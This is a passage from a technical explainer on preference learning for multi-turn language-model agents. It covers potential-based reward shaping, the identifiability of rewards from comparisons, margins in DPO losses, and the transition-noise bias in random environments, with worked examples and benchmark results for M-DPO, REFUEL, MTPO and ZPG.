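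| Discounted potential difference, γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] | γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) | Same start state, and a potential of zero at the end (or equal end potentials and lengths) |
| Undiscounted potential difference in a discounted sum, γ^t [Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] | −Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ) Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t) + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T) | Not in general, unless γ = 1 |

### Potential-based shaping

Potential differences have a longer history in reinforcement learning, where developers add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. This practice, reward shaping, can backfire if the agent collects the extra rewards instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of the form

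F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential Φ. They also proved that no other form is safe in every environment. Without discounting, the intuition is that the agent repays on leaving a state whatever it gained on entering, so going round in circles earns nothing.

*TACO* (2026), a training method for tool-using agents, restates the proof in terms of action values. If Φ is zero at the end of the episode, the bonuses along any trajectory sum to −Φ(s_0), and the optimal value of every action in state s falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. *TACO* uses the correctness of a trial answer at a given point in the run as its potential, and rewards a tool call by how much it raises that correctness. It uses the theorem to support the form of this reward, but does not claim that the guarantee covers the whole method. The trial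 answer only approximates the value of the state, and training normalises the signal within a group before applying it to complete runs.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy is unique and shaping leaves it exactly as it was. The soft value falls from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s), so without discounting the advantage becomes

r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

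Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) for some potential function Φ. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy, so every log-ratio is the same, and they imply the same preferences between complete responses to one prompt. In each class of equivalent rewards, β times the log-ratio is the reward whose soft value is zero in every state.

In the example of two successive choices between L and R, the log-ratios of 0.194 and 0.566 along LL are therefore a reward equivalent to the single reward of 2 at the end.

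Rafailov and colleagues interpret the potential in a language model as, for each state, an arbitrary constant added to all the logits. Logits are the raw numbers, one for each possible next token, that the model converts into probabilities. Adding the constant leaves these probabilities, and therefore the policy, unchanged. If one reads the logits as action values, however, the constant changes the rewards they imply. Comparisons of complete responses cannot determine the constant.

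These results depend on the potential's value at the end of the episode. When the state is the whole transcript, any free function f can be rewritten as a potential difference by defining Φ(s_t) as the sum of f over the states visited after s_0, up to and including s_t. The difference Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) is then f(s_{t+1}). The term still does not cancel, because Φ(s_T) is the full sum and varies between trajectories. To establish that a potential-based term cancels, one therefore also has to check Φ(s_T).

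*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives Φ = 0 at terminal states as the standard condition and notes that a learned potential will not satisfy it automatically, so the developer has to impose it. For example, each run in *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on electronic design automation, starts from an empty layout, so Φ(s_0) is constant, but the final layout depends on the agent's actions. The shaping correction therefore depends on the final layout too, and it would cancel in a comparison of two finished designs only if their potentials were equal.

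Extra terms that depend on the action do not generally telescope. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers adding a multiple of a second model's log-probability, or of its action value, to the DPO reward at each step. The added total then depends on the whole sequence of actions and can change which action is optimal. Some terms that depend on the action do telescope, however. In a deterministic environment, the action determines the next state, so a potential difference is a function of the current state and action, but its sum over the trajectory still telescopes.

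### What comparisons can reveal about a reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that unlimited comparisons of complete trajectories, made by annotators who follow the logistic rule exactly, determine the reward up to two kinds of change. The first is any change to the reward on transitions that no trajectory from a start state can reach. The second is the addition of a potential difference in which Φ is zero at terminal states and has the same value k at all start states.

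The argument for undiscounted episodes is short. Suppose two rewards imply the same preferences between all complete trajectories from s_0, and let d be the difference between them at each step. The sum of d must be the same on every complete trajectory. Now take any reachable state s and two ways of finishing the episode from there. Both can follow the same beginning, so the sum of d from s to the end must also be the same for both. Call this sum D(s). A step from s to s′ then has

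d = D(s) − D(s′),

which is a potential difference with Φ = −D, and D is zero at the end. Any quantity that cancels from every comparison of complete trajectories with a common start must therefore be a potential difference. A constant per step fits the rule if all episodes have the same length, because D(s) is then c times the number of steps remaining.

How much of the reward remains undetermined depends on which trajectories are compared. In Skalse and colleagues' result, the start states must share the value k because annotators may compare trajectories from different starts. Preference datasets for language models usually compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant. We then cannot tell from the data whether the responses to one prompt are better than those to another, but choosing a good response does not require that comparison, since the policy cannot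 choose its prompt.

Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between arbitrary fragments determine the reward on every possible transition, so no potential stays hidden. For example, a single step can be compared with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, which reveals the reward for that step. This extra information complicates trajectory-level DPO, because the potential differences that a loss could safely omit for complete runs now affect the labels.

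Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate at which labels disagree indicates the size of the gap in utility, whereas a perfectly consistent annotator reveals only which return is larger. Doubling every utility would leave that order unchanged but have the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. The result is an upper limit on what real data can reveal because, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, datasets are finite and people seldom behave exactly as the assumed model predicts.

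### What a surviving term does to the policy

Let Δ_θ be the difference between the two trajectory scores and m the difference between the two sums of state-dependent terms, C(τ_w) − C(τ_l). Training does not differentiate m, so the gradient of −log σ(Δ_θ + m) is

−σ( −Δ_θ − m ) ∇Δ_θ.

The term does not change ∇Δ_θ, so the update for this pair keeps its direction and only its weight changes. At the start of training, the weight is 0.27 with m = 1 and 0.73 with m = −1, compared with 0.5 without the term.

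The effect can still be serious, because the weights determine where the updates from conflicting labels balance. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer path A to path B. Without a surviving term, the updates balance when A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If a surviving term adds 1 to A's side, they balance when A's score is 0.595 below B's. The trained policy then moves from the reference towards B, the path most annotators rejected, even though every update had the right direction.

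The final policy can be described exactly under four conditions:

- transitions are deterministic;
- all comparisons share a start state;
- the reference policy gives every trajectory a positive probability, and the comparisons cover them all;
- the trained policy can represent any distribution over actions.

Suppose people judge by a utility u(τ), and the developer adds F(τ) = Σ f(s_t) to the score. The expected loss is lowest when the predicted preferences match people's actual preferences, which requires

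S_θ(τ) + F(τ) = u(τ) + constant.

The trajectory score must therefore equal u − F plus a constant. That is the score of the optimal policy for the utility u − F, which gives each trajectory a probability

π_θ(τ) ∝ π_ref(τ) exp( [ u(τ) − F(τ) ] / β ).

Because of the minus sign, adding a bonus for a state inside the loss makes the policy visit that state less. The bonus accounts for part of people's preference, which leaves less for the log-ratios to explain. Omitting a term that belongs in the formula instead moves the policy towards trajectories where the sum of that term is high.

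A small β magnifies the error. An uncancelled difference of 0.5 changes the relative odds of two trajectories by a factor of 1.6 when β = 1 and 148 when β = 0.1.

### The two-choice example with an added term

In the two-choice example, a small term can reverse a decision. If f(L) = 0.5 for the state reached by a first L and f = 0 everywhere else, the paths LL and LR each gain 0.5 inside the loss, so the policy fits utilities that are 0.5 lower for both.

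| Path | Utility u | Sum of f | Fitted utility | Probability without f | Probability with f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.426 |
| LR | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.072 | 0.058 |
| RL | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.258 |
| RR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.197 | 0.258 |

The soft value of L falls from 1.434 to 0.934, just below R's value of 1. The probability of choosing L first falls from 0.607 to 0.483, so R becomes the more likely first choice. After a first L, the policy still chooses L again with probability 0.881, because the extra 0.5 applies equally to both continuations. The policy's expected utility falls from 1.46 to 1.37.

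The predicted preferences match the labels just as well with f as without it, so the minimum loss is the same. A developer could not detect the problem from the training loss and would have to look at how the agent behaves.

We now replace f with a potential Φ that is 0.5 at L and zero elsewhere, including at the start and the end. Entering L adds 0.5 and leaving it subtracts 0.5, so the sum is zero on all four paths and the policy is the same as without the potential.

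The result changes if the runs stop after the first choice. A run truncated at L keeps its gain of 0.5, while a run truncated at R has gained nothing. Suppose annotators judge the truncated runs by what can still follow and prefer L with probability 0.607, which corresponds to the gap of 0.434 between the two soft values. With the potential in the loss, the fitted gap between the log-ratios is 0.434 − 0.5 = −0.066. The fitted probability of L is then 0.483, the same as with the free function.

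The same problem arises in ordinary reinforcement learning when developers cut episodes off at a fixed length. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes Grzes's (2017) remedy, which sets the potential to zero in the state where the episode stops. The paper does not adopt it, because every run that failed to reach the goal would then receive the same return, and the agent would learn nothing from coming close. The paper accepts that the optimal policy may change in exchange for faster learning.

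### Deliberate margins

Some developers put a margin in the loss on purpose. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write the general form as

−log σ( Δ_θ − m ),  with m > 0,

so that the preferred response must lead by more than m before the weight falls below one half. A positive m always counts against whichever response won the label. A term left over from a derivation behaves differently, because C(τ_w) − C(τ_l) changes sign when the labels are swapped.

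The margin m affects what the policy learns from noisy labels. For a pair with a utility gap of 1, 73% of labels favour the better response. With m = 1 on every label, the loss for this pair is lowest at a score gap of 1.65, compared with 1 when there is no margin. For a pair that splits annotators evenly, the fitted gap stays at zero. The margin widens the gap between two responses but does not reverse it, whereas a state-dependent term that does not cancel can.

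Yang and colleagues propose a margin in a constrained variant of DPO. To the usual objective of reward minus the KL penalty, they add λ times the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. The conditions for an optimum then contain the reciprocals of the optimal policy's probabilities. Yang and colleagues replace these with the reference policy's probabilities, so that the margin stays fixed during training:

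m = λ [ 1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x) ].

Setting λ = 0 recovers DPO. A large enough λ provably makes the optimal policy give every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, even where the reference policy strongly favours the rejected one. On Arena-Hard, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 points. The improvement on AlpacaEval 2, another test judged by a language model, was smaller, from 25.1% to 26.6% after controlling for length.

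The guarantee assumes that the response labelled as preferred is the better one. Yang and colleagues state that preference data always has a positive reward gap, but under the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of labels favour the worse response when the gap is 1. A policy forced to agree with every label would also agree with these incorrect ones.

Sun and colleagues have the opposite worry, that many close comparisons have unreliable labels. Their method sets a separate margin for each pair, larger when the current policy already separates the pair clearly and smaller when the scores are nearly equal. A regularisation term keeps the margins from moving too far from uniform. They relate the method to label smoothing, which trains on each pair as if its label had a small chance of being wrong. Adding the method to SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, raised the Arena-Hard win rate of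 Mistral-7B-Instruct from 20.7% to 22.9%.

The two methods can therefore adjust the margin in opposite directions on a difficult pair. Yang and colleagues increase it when the reference policy gives both responses a low probability, because they assume the policy needs a stronger training signal. Sun and colleagues reduce it when the scores are close, because they assume the label may be wrong. Their results do not show which method is better, because the two groups used different training data and their DPO baselines for Llama-3-8B-Instruct differ by about 4 points on Arena-Hard.

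Both sets of experiments also use single responses, and the reciprocal margin would be hard to apply to trajectories. A sequence of 100 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so λ would have to be comparably small to keep the margin near 1. Longer sequences would need an even smaller λ, and the less probable trajectory in each pair would determine almost the entire margin. Yang and colleagues' second variant avoids reciprocals by requiring a minimum log-probability lead for the preferred response and computing the margin from how far the reference policy falls short of that lead. This form looks easier to extend to trajectories, because log-probabilities add up over actions and the sum can leave out the environment's probabilities.

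## Environments that respond at random

When an environment responds at random, the correct loss contains a margin that is not set by the developer. It equals the difference in luck between the two runs, where luck means how much better the environment's responses turned out than expected. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) derived this margin in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, while training language models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. The margin is zero for most tasks of that kind, but not for conversations with people.

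### The transition-noise term

In a deterministic environment, the value of an action includes the soft value of the one state that follows. If several states can follow, the policy must choose before it knows which one will occur, so the average over those states takes the place of the single value. Write E[V(s_{t+1})] for the mean soft value of the next state, given the current state and action. The identity for the optimal policy becomes

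β log[ π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] = r(s_t, a_t) + E[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_t).

The values no longer telescope when we add up the steps, because each step contributes an expected next value while the following step subtracts the value of the state that actually occurred. Adding and subtracting V(s_{t+1}) at every step restores the telescoping and collects the mismatches in a separate sum:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} r(s_t, a_t) = β Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} log[ π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] + V(s_0) + Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} ( V(s_{t+1}) − E[V(s_{t+1})] ).

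The last sum is the transition-noise term. Each step adds a positive amount if the environment's response was better than average for that action, a negative amount if it was worse, and zero if only one response was possible. Xiong and colleagues put the whole reward at the end of the episode, but the same derivation works with rewards at intermediate steps.

A shared start state cancels V(s_0) but not the noise, because the environment draws its responses separately for each run. Suppose two runs of the timetable assistant make the same tool call on different evenings. One listing shows a late train and the other shows that the operator has cancelled it. The assistant reports each listing accurately, and the annotator prefers the run with the train. The log-ratios of the two identical calls cancel, so the loss depends only on the answers. The update then lowers the probability of correctly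 reporting the cancellation.

The noise does not cancel out in a large dataset, even though it averages to zero over many runs of any fixed policy. It is inside the logistic function, which is nearly flat for large gaps, so a very lucky run changes the labels little more than a moderately lucky one.

Xiong and colleagues also bound the size of the noise. With probability at least 0.9, its absolute value is at most

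4 ( Σ σ_t² )^½,

where σ_t² is the variance of V(s_{t+1}) given s_t and a_t. If these variances are the same on every run, the bound follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which would allow 3.2 in place of 4. The square root means that the noise grows more slowly than the episode. With 16 random responses, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the total has a standard deviation of 2 and the bound is 8. Even a difference of 2 is large inside the loss, since it moves a predicted preference from 0.5 to 0.88.

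The bound applies to a run drawn at random, but pairing successes with failures selects runs partly by luck. The preferred runs will therefore tend to have positive noise and the rejected runs negative noise.

### A gamble and a safe choice

A small example shows how far the noise can move the trained policy. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 0.5 and a gamble that gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The agent collects the reward in a forced second step, so the state after a win has a soft value of 10 and the state after a loss has 0. The reference policy picks each action with probability 0.5, and β = 1.

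The gamble is worth 1 on average, so the optimal policy gambles with probability e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5) = 0.622, and V(s_0) = log[(e¹ + e^0.5)/2] = 0.781. In each row below, the return is the sum of the other three numbers.

| Run | Return | Trajectory score under π* | V(s_0) | Transition noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, win | 10 | 0.219 | 0.781 | 9 |
| Gamble, loss | 0 | 0.219 | 0.781 | −1 |
| Safe | 0.5 | −0.281 | 0.781 | 0 |

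Suppose annotators compare finished runs and follow the Bradley–Terry model. They prefer a winning gamble to a safe run with probability σ(9.5) = 0.9999, and a losing gamble with probability σ(−0.5) = 0.378. Averaged over wins and losses, they prefer the gamble with probability 0.1 × 0.9999 + 0.9 × 0.378 = 0.440.

The summed loss gives the gamble the same score whether it won or lost, so minimising it can only match this overall rate. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the trained policy's probability of gambling equals the fitted preference rate, so it is 0.440 instead of 0.622. Pairs of two gambles do not affect training, because their scores are always equal. The reference policy earns 0.75 on average, the optimal policy 0.81 and the trained policy 0.72, so training has made the agent worse. More data would not help, because 0.440 minimises the expected loss.

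With the noise included as a margin, the loss predicts σ(Δ + 9) for comparisons with a winning gamble and σ(Δ − 1) for comparisons with a losing one, where Δ is the gamble's score minus the safe action's score. At Δ = 0.5 these predictions are σ(9.5) and σ(−0.5), which match the labels exactly, and the policy gambles with probability 0.622.

Without the margin, the loss fails because the labels depend mainly on how often one run beats another and only weakly on by how much. A prize of 10 wins 99.99% of comparisons with the safe run, but a prize of 5 would still win 98.9%. For a gamble with an even chance of 2 or nothing, which also has a mean of 1, the summed loss gives a probability of 0.598, only slightly below 0.622. Rare, large outcomes can reverse the sign of the fitted gap, while luck that is symmetric around its mean only shrinks the gap towards zero.

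Rare losses are the more dangerous case. If the gamble is instead a risky action that pays 1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise, its mean payoff of 0 is lower than the safe action's, and the optimal policy takes it with probability 0.378. Under the summed loss, that probability is 0.560, because the risky action wins most comparisons.

### The whole trajectory as one action

The common shortcut of replacing the response y with the trajectory τ in the single-response derivation seems to avoid the noise altogether. It looks for the best probability distribution over whole trajectories, allowing for the penalty, and finds

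p*(τ) = p_ref(τ) exp( R(τ)/β ) / Z(s_0),

where R(τ) is the return and Z(s_0) sums the numerator over all trajectories from s_0. Z(s_0) and the environment's probabilities cancel as before, which leaves the summed loss with no noise term.

However, no policy can produce p*, because the exponential factor tilts the environment's probabilities as well as the policy's. In the gamble example, p* gambles with probability 0.9993. Given that it gambles, it wins with probability

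0.1 e¹⁰ / ( 0.1 e¹⁰ + 0.9 ) = 0.9996,

although the true chance is 0.1. The constant β log Z(s_0) is 7.0, while the best value any real policy can reach is 0.781. The policy controls only the choice to gamble, so training cannot reach p* and settles on 0.440 instead.

Xiong and colleagues make this substitution and get the same formula as in their own derivation, but they warn that it does not always lead to the optimal policy.

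### Tool-assisted mathematics

Xiong and colleagues called the summed loss multi-turn DPO (M-DPO) and tested it on a task with almost no noise. The model reasons in words, writes Python code, reads the interpreter's output and continues, for up to six rounds. Training masks the problem statement and the interpreter's messages. The two test sets are GSM8K, with 1,319 grade-school word problems, and MATH, with 5,000 harder problems in subjects such as algebra, geometry and probability.

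Xiong and colleagues first trained each model with supervised fine-tuning on up to 510,000 worked solutions that used code. They then split 60,000 training problems into three parts and ran one round of preference training on each. In every round they sampled 30 attempts per problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous round's. They checked the final answers and paired one random correct attempt with one random incorrect attempt. Models sometimes ignored an error message and produced a memorised answer, so they deleted correct attempts whose last code output showed a bug. This left 15,000 to 20,000 pairs per round. The model from each round became the reference policy for the next.

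One baseline, reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT), trains only on the model's correct attempts. Another, single-turn DPO, uses the same iterative procedure as M-DPO but treats the transcript as one response and does not mask the interpreter's messages. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, then on MATH.

| Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | RAFT | Single-turn DPO | M-DPO |
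|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 |
| CodeGemma-1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 |

M-DPO beat single-turn DPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points in all eight comparisons. The smallest gaps are close to the sampling error of the test sets, but the consistent direction is good evidence that masking helps. Xiong and colleagues describe attempts in which bad code produced long, strange outputs, which an unmasked loss would train the model to predict. These comparisons cannot show what the noise term does, because neither loss includes it and it is hardly needed for this task.

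The iterative procedure mattered at least as much as the mask. For Gemma-1.1, the three rounds raised GSM8K accuracy to 81.5%, 82.5% and 83.9%. Keeping the supervised model as the reference policy throughout lowered the final figure to 79.9% and reduced MATH accuracy from 51.2% to 48.0%. With an updated reference, β = 0.1 did better than 0.01 or 0.5. The smallest β gave the largest gain in the first round, but the model's attempts then became too similar to provide useful pairs. Sampling only from the current model also lowered MATH accuracy, to 49.5%.

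The trained and untrained models performed about equally well when they had more than 16 attempts per problem and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Preference training had made correct solutions more frequent on problems the model could already solve occasionally, but had enabled it to solve few others.

### Code and people

M-DPO is nearly exact here because the same program, run after the same history, almost always gives the same output. Exceptions include programs that draw random numbers without a fixed seed, read the clock, fetch a web page or run close to a time limit. Agents that use live search or booking systems often get different outputs from the same request, because the underlying data changes between runs.

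Human replies, by contrast, vary. Two people can answer the same message differently, and so can one person on two occasions. Much of this variation comes from facts missing from the transcript. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) built a simulated lesson in which each student prefers one way of learning, such as discussion or hands-on work, and the teacher does not know which. A teacher who opens with a lecture may get an eager reply or an anxious one. The student's preference determines much of the reply, but the reply is random from the teacher's side, and the soft value of the conversation changes with it.

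Xiong and colleagues state that their loss is biased when the environment responds at random and does not lead to the optimal policy. Developers can remove the bias in several ways, but each loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

### Estimating the margin

The most direct remedy is to estimate the noise and put it in the loss. Xiong and colleagues propose using the soft Bellman equation to train a value network, a second model that predicts V(s). For each step in the data, one would sample several possible responses from the environment, average their predicted values, and subtract that average from the predicted value of the response that occurred. Summing these differences over a run gives its noise, and the margin is the preferred run's noise minus the rejected run's. They leave the method to future work, so it has no experimental results.

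An imperfect estimate can still help. Suppose the value network values a win in the gamble at 8 instead of 10. The estimated noise is then 7.2 for a win and −0.8 for a loss, and the trained policy gambles with probability 0.574, which is much closer to 0.622 than 0.440 is. In a long conversation, however, the errors at different steps could add up.

This approach requires a second model and access to an environment or simulator that can respond repeatedly to the same action. The second model also needs reward information for training. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this blurs the distinction between direct preference learning and ordinary reinforcement learning.

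The theoretical analysis also covers a more complex algorithm, which fits models of the utility and the environment's responses, then finds the best policy under these models. For many standard classes of problem, its average shortfall from the optimal policy shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. This result applies to random environments, but the experiments used the simpler M-DPO loss.

### Paired rollouts from a shared history

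REFUEL, introduced by Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) in *Regressing the Relative Future*, avoids the value network by running the environment twice from the same point. The current policy holds a conversation with a simulated user, and the method picks one turn at random. It then goes back to that turn, samples a second reply from the policy and continues the conversation to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

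Call the shared history s, the two replies a and a′, the two final rewards R and R′, and the current policy π_k. REFUEL chooses the next policy π to minimise the average of

( β log[ π(a|s) / π_k(a|s) ] − β log[ π(a′|s) / π_k(a′|s) ] − (R − R′) )².

Both replies start from the same state, so its normalising constant cancels, as in ordinary DPO. The user's later replies still make R − R′ random, but the squared loss gives the correct result because the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the target. In the gamble, the target is 9.5 one time in ten and −0.5 otherwise, so its mean is 0.5. One exact update from the uniform policy then gives the correct probability of 0.622.

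Estimating the average accurately may take many samples. In the gamble, the target has a standard deviation of 3, so estimating the gap of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 900 pairs.

REFUEL's optimum also differs slightly from that of the summed loss. Each round estimates how well the current policy would do after each reply and penalises departure from that policy, so repeated rounds can move far from the starting model. Gao and colleagues prove that, if the regression is accurate, at least one round produces a policy nearly as good as any policy whose conversations and replies the training data cover.

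In the main test, Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user in conversations of up to five turns, and REFUEL trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. GPT-4 then compared each trained model with the untrained one on 500 conversations. REBEL, in the table, is an earlier method from the same group that applies the squared loss to single turns.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average win rate (%) |
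|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, last turn only, fresh conversations | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| DPO, paired continuations of stored histories | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| REBEL, paired continuations of stored histories | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, second round | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

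REFUEL did best among the trained models from the third turn onwards, but the much larger Llama-3.1-70B was clearly better on average. Gao and colleagues emphasise that REFUEL beat the larger model in long conversations. Those wins came only at turns four and five, by 3 to 4 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

None of these baselines uses the summed trajectory loss, so the table does not measure the bias from leaving out the noise. The closest comparison is between the two methods that continue stored histories, which collect data in the same way but use different losses. The squared loss did 1.5 points better on average, which is the direction the theory predicts. However, this difference is small compared with the sampling error, and the squared loss also uses the size of each reward gap, which could help even without randomness.

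In a second experiment, users' questions came from existing datasets and did not depend on the model's answers. REFUEL still won 82.8% of comparisons on Anthropic's dialogue dataset, compared with 80.2% for the best baseline, and 79.6% compared with 73.4% on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks. Both continuations of a conversation contained the same user questions, so randomness in the user's reactions cannot explain these gains. Training on the model's own histories and optimising beyond the next turn are more likely causes.

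REFUEL requires returning to an earlier point in a conversation and continuing from there. This is easy with text, because the developer can give the model the first part of a transcript and let a simulated user continue. A real customer cannot respond to the third message as if the rest of the conversation had not happened. REFUEL also needs new conversations in every round and a reward model whose scores are accurate in magnitude as well as in ranking.

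### Optimising the chance of being preferred

Lang and colleagues train a preference model that takes two finished conversations and outputs the probability that a judge would prefer the first, rather than assuming that each conversation has a utility. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after accounting for the penalty for departing from the reference policy. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred conversation.

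For policies π and π′, MTPO defines the value of an action as

Q(s_t, a_t) = E[ P(s_T ≻ π′) − β Σ_{k=t}^{T−1} KL( π(·|s_k) ‖ π_ref(·|s_k) ) ],

where P(s_T ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers the finished conversation to one produced by π′. The expectation runs over the environment's responses and π's later actions, so the definition already averages over luck. Unusually, π′ starts from the beginning of the episode and not from s_t. A reply therefore has to lead to a conversation that beats those in which the agent took a different path from the start.

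In each round, MTPO sets π′ to the current policy and updates

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^{βη} π(a|s)^{1−βη} exp( η Q(s, a) ),

where η is a step size. With exact values and finitely many states, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy falls at least in proportion to one over the number of rounds. The version for language models approximates this with a value network and policy gradients. It has to keep a policy, a reference policy, a value network and a preference model, and to generate new conversations throughout training.

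In the gamble, MTPO's equilibrium policy gambles with probability 0.485 at β = 1, rather than 0.622, because annotators prefer the gamble to the safe action in only 44% of comparisons. As β falls, this probability approaches zero. MTPO's solution is correct for a developer who wants users to prefer the result as often as possible, but one who cares about the average outcome would want the agent to gamble. The choice of objective matters most for rare disasters, because MTPO counts each one as a single lost comparison however bad it is.

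Lang and colleagues tested MTPO on the simulated lessons. Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the results. With a 770-million-parameter model, their best variant beat the supervised model in 91% of comparisons, reinforcement learning from preferences between single turns in 72%, and a version that learned a reward from whole conversations in 71%. At 3 billion parameters, the win rate against the version with the learned reward rose to 86%. These results show close agreement with one judge, but are weaker evidence that students would learn more.

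In a second task, the goal was to sell a car for as much as possible. With an exact source of preferences, MTPO scored 57.1, close to the 58.4 of ordinary reinforcement learning on the price. With learned models, MTPO scored 58.6 and the method that learned a reward scored 53.2. Optimising the chance of being preferred therefore did not noticeably lower the average price in this task. None of these comparisons included a trajectory-level version of DPO.

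### Estimating the gradient from comparisons

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) introduces ZPG, an algorithm that makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs the original and changed policies many times, and asks people which runs they prefer. If people prefer the changed policy's runs, ZPG moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise it moves them in the opposite direction. This method is called zeroth-order because it estimates a gradient from comparisons of outcomes. It uses no formula for the optimal policy.

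ZPG keeps luck from biasing the estimate by calculating a utility gap for each pair of runs before averaging over pairs. It shows each pair to many evaluators and converts their vote share into a utility gap by inverting the logistic function. In the gamble, the average gap is 0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.5, which is correct. Averaging the votes before inverting gives −0.24, the same error as in the summed loss.

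Large gaps are hard to measure this way. When the true gap is 9.5, only about one evaluator in 13,000 disagrees with the majority, so a panel of 1,000 will usually be unanimous. ZPG then limits the estimate to the largest gap the rewards allow.

The number of judgements is the main obstacle. Zhang and Ying's upper bound on it grows with the eighth power of the number of parameters, so doubling the size of the policy multiplies the bound by 256. They prove only that the algorithm approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, which may not be the best policy. A second version, ZBCPG, changes a few parameters at a time, which saves memory and allows parallel runs, but has the same bound.

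Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to language models in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. They change the output layer and check whether the preferred response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, which requires no new human judgements. Because the method uses fixed pairs of single responses, it does not address randomness in the environment.

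Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a five-by-five grid in which an agent makes 20 moves and collects positive or negative rewards from the squares. The environment reverses each move with probability 0.4. Each update to the 100-parameter policy used a million judgements, with 1,000 simulated evaluators judging each of 1,000 pairs of runs. The average returns were 1.94 for ZPG, 1.91 for ZBCPG, 1.80 for PPO with a learned reward model, 1.71 for DPO with newly generated runs and −4.13 for DPO with a fixed dataset.

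The bias cannot explain most of the −4.13 result, because DPO with new runs uses the same loss in the same random environment and reaches 1.71. Zhang and Ying also blame the poor reference policy, which the penalty keeps the trained policy close to. The gap of 0.23 between ZPG and DPO with new runs is a better guide to the effect of the bias, although slow convergence may account for part of that gap. Isolating the effect of the noise would require running the same comparison without reversed moves, or training DPO on the same pairs with and without the correct margin.

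The summed loss can be useful even where it is theoretically biased. On τ-bench, where the simulated customer's replies can vary, ETO improved on supervised fine-tuning at two of the three model sizes that Chen and Yuille tried. Their tests do not show how much more the agents would have gained from a loss that accounted for the noise.

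## Comparing segments that start in different states

In robotics and control, annotators often compare short clips from longer recordings, as in Christiano et al. (2017). A clip is quicker to judge than a complete run, and one recording supplies many clips. But two clips rarely start in the same state, and most stop before the episode ends. The soft values of each clip's first and last states can then remain in the objective, even in a deterministic environment.

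### The values at the ends of a clip

Write s_start and s_end for the first and last states of a segment, and S for its score, which is β times the sum of its log-ratios. If we add up the identity for the optimal policy over the segment, the intermediate values telescope but the two end values remain:

Σ r(s_t, a_t) = S + V(s_start) − V(s_end).

The usual assumption, called the partial-return model, is that people judge a clip by the reward summed over it. The probability of preferring clip w to clip l is then

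σ( S_w − S_l + [V(s_start) − V(s_end)]_w − [V(s_start) − V(s_end)]_l ).

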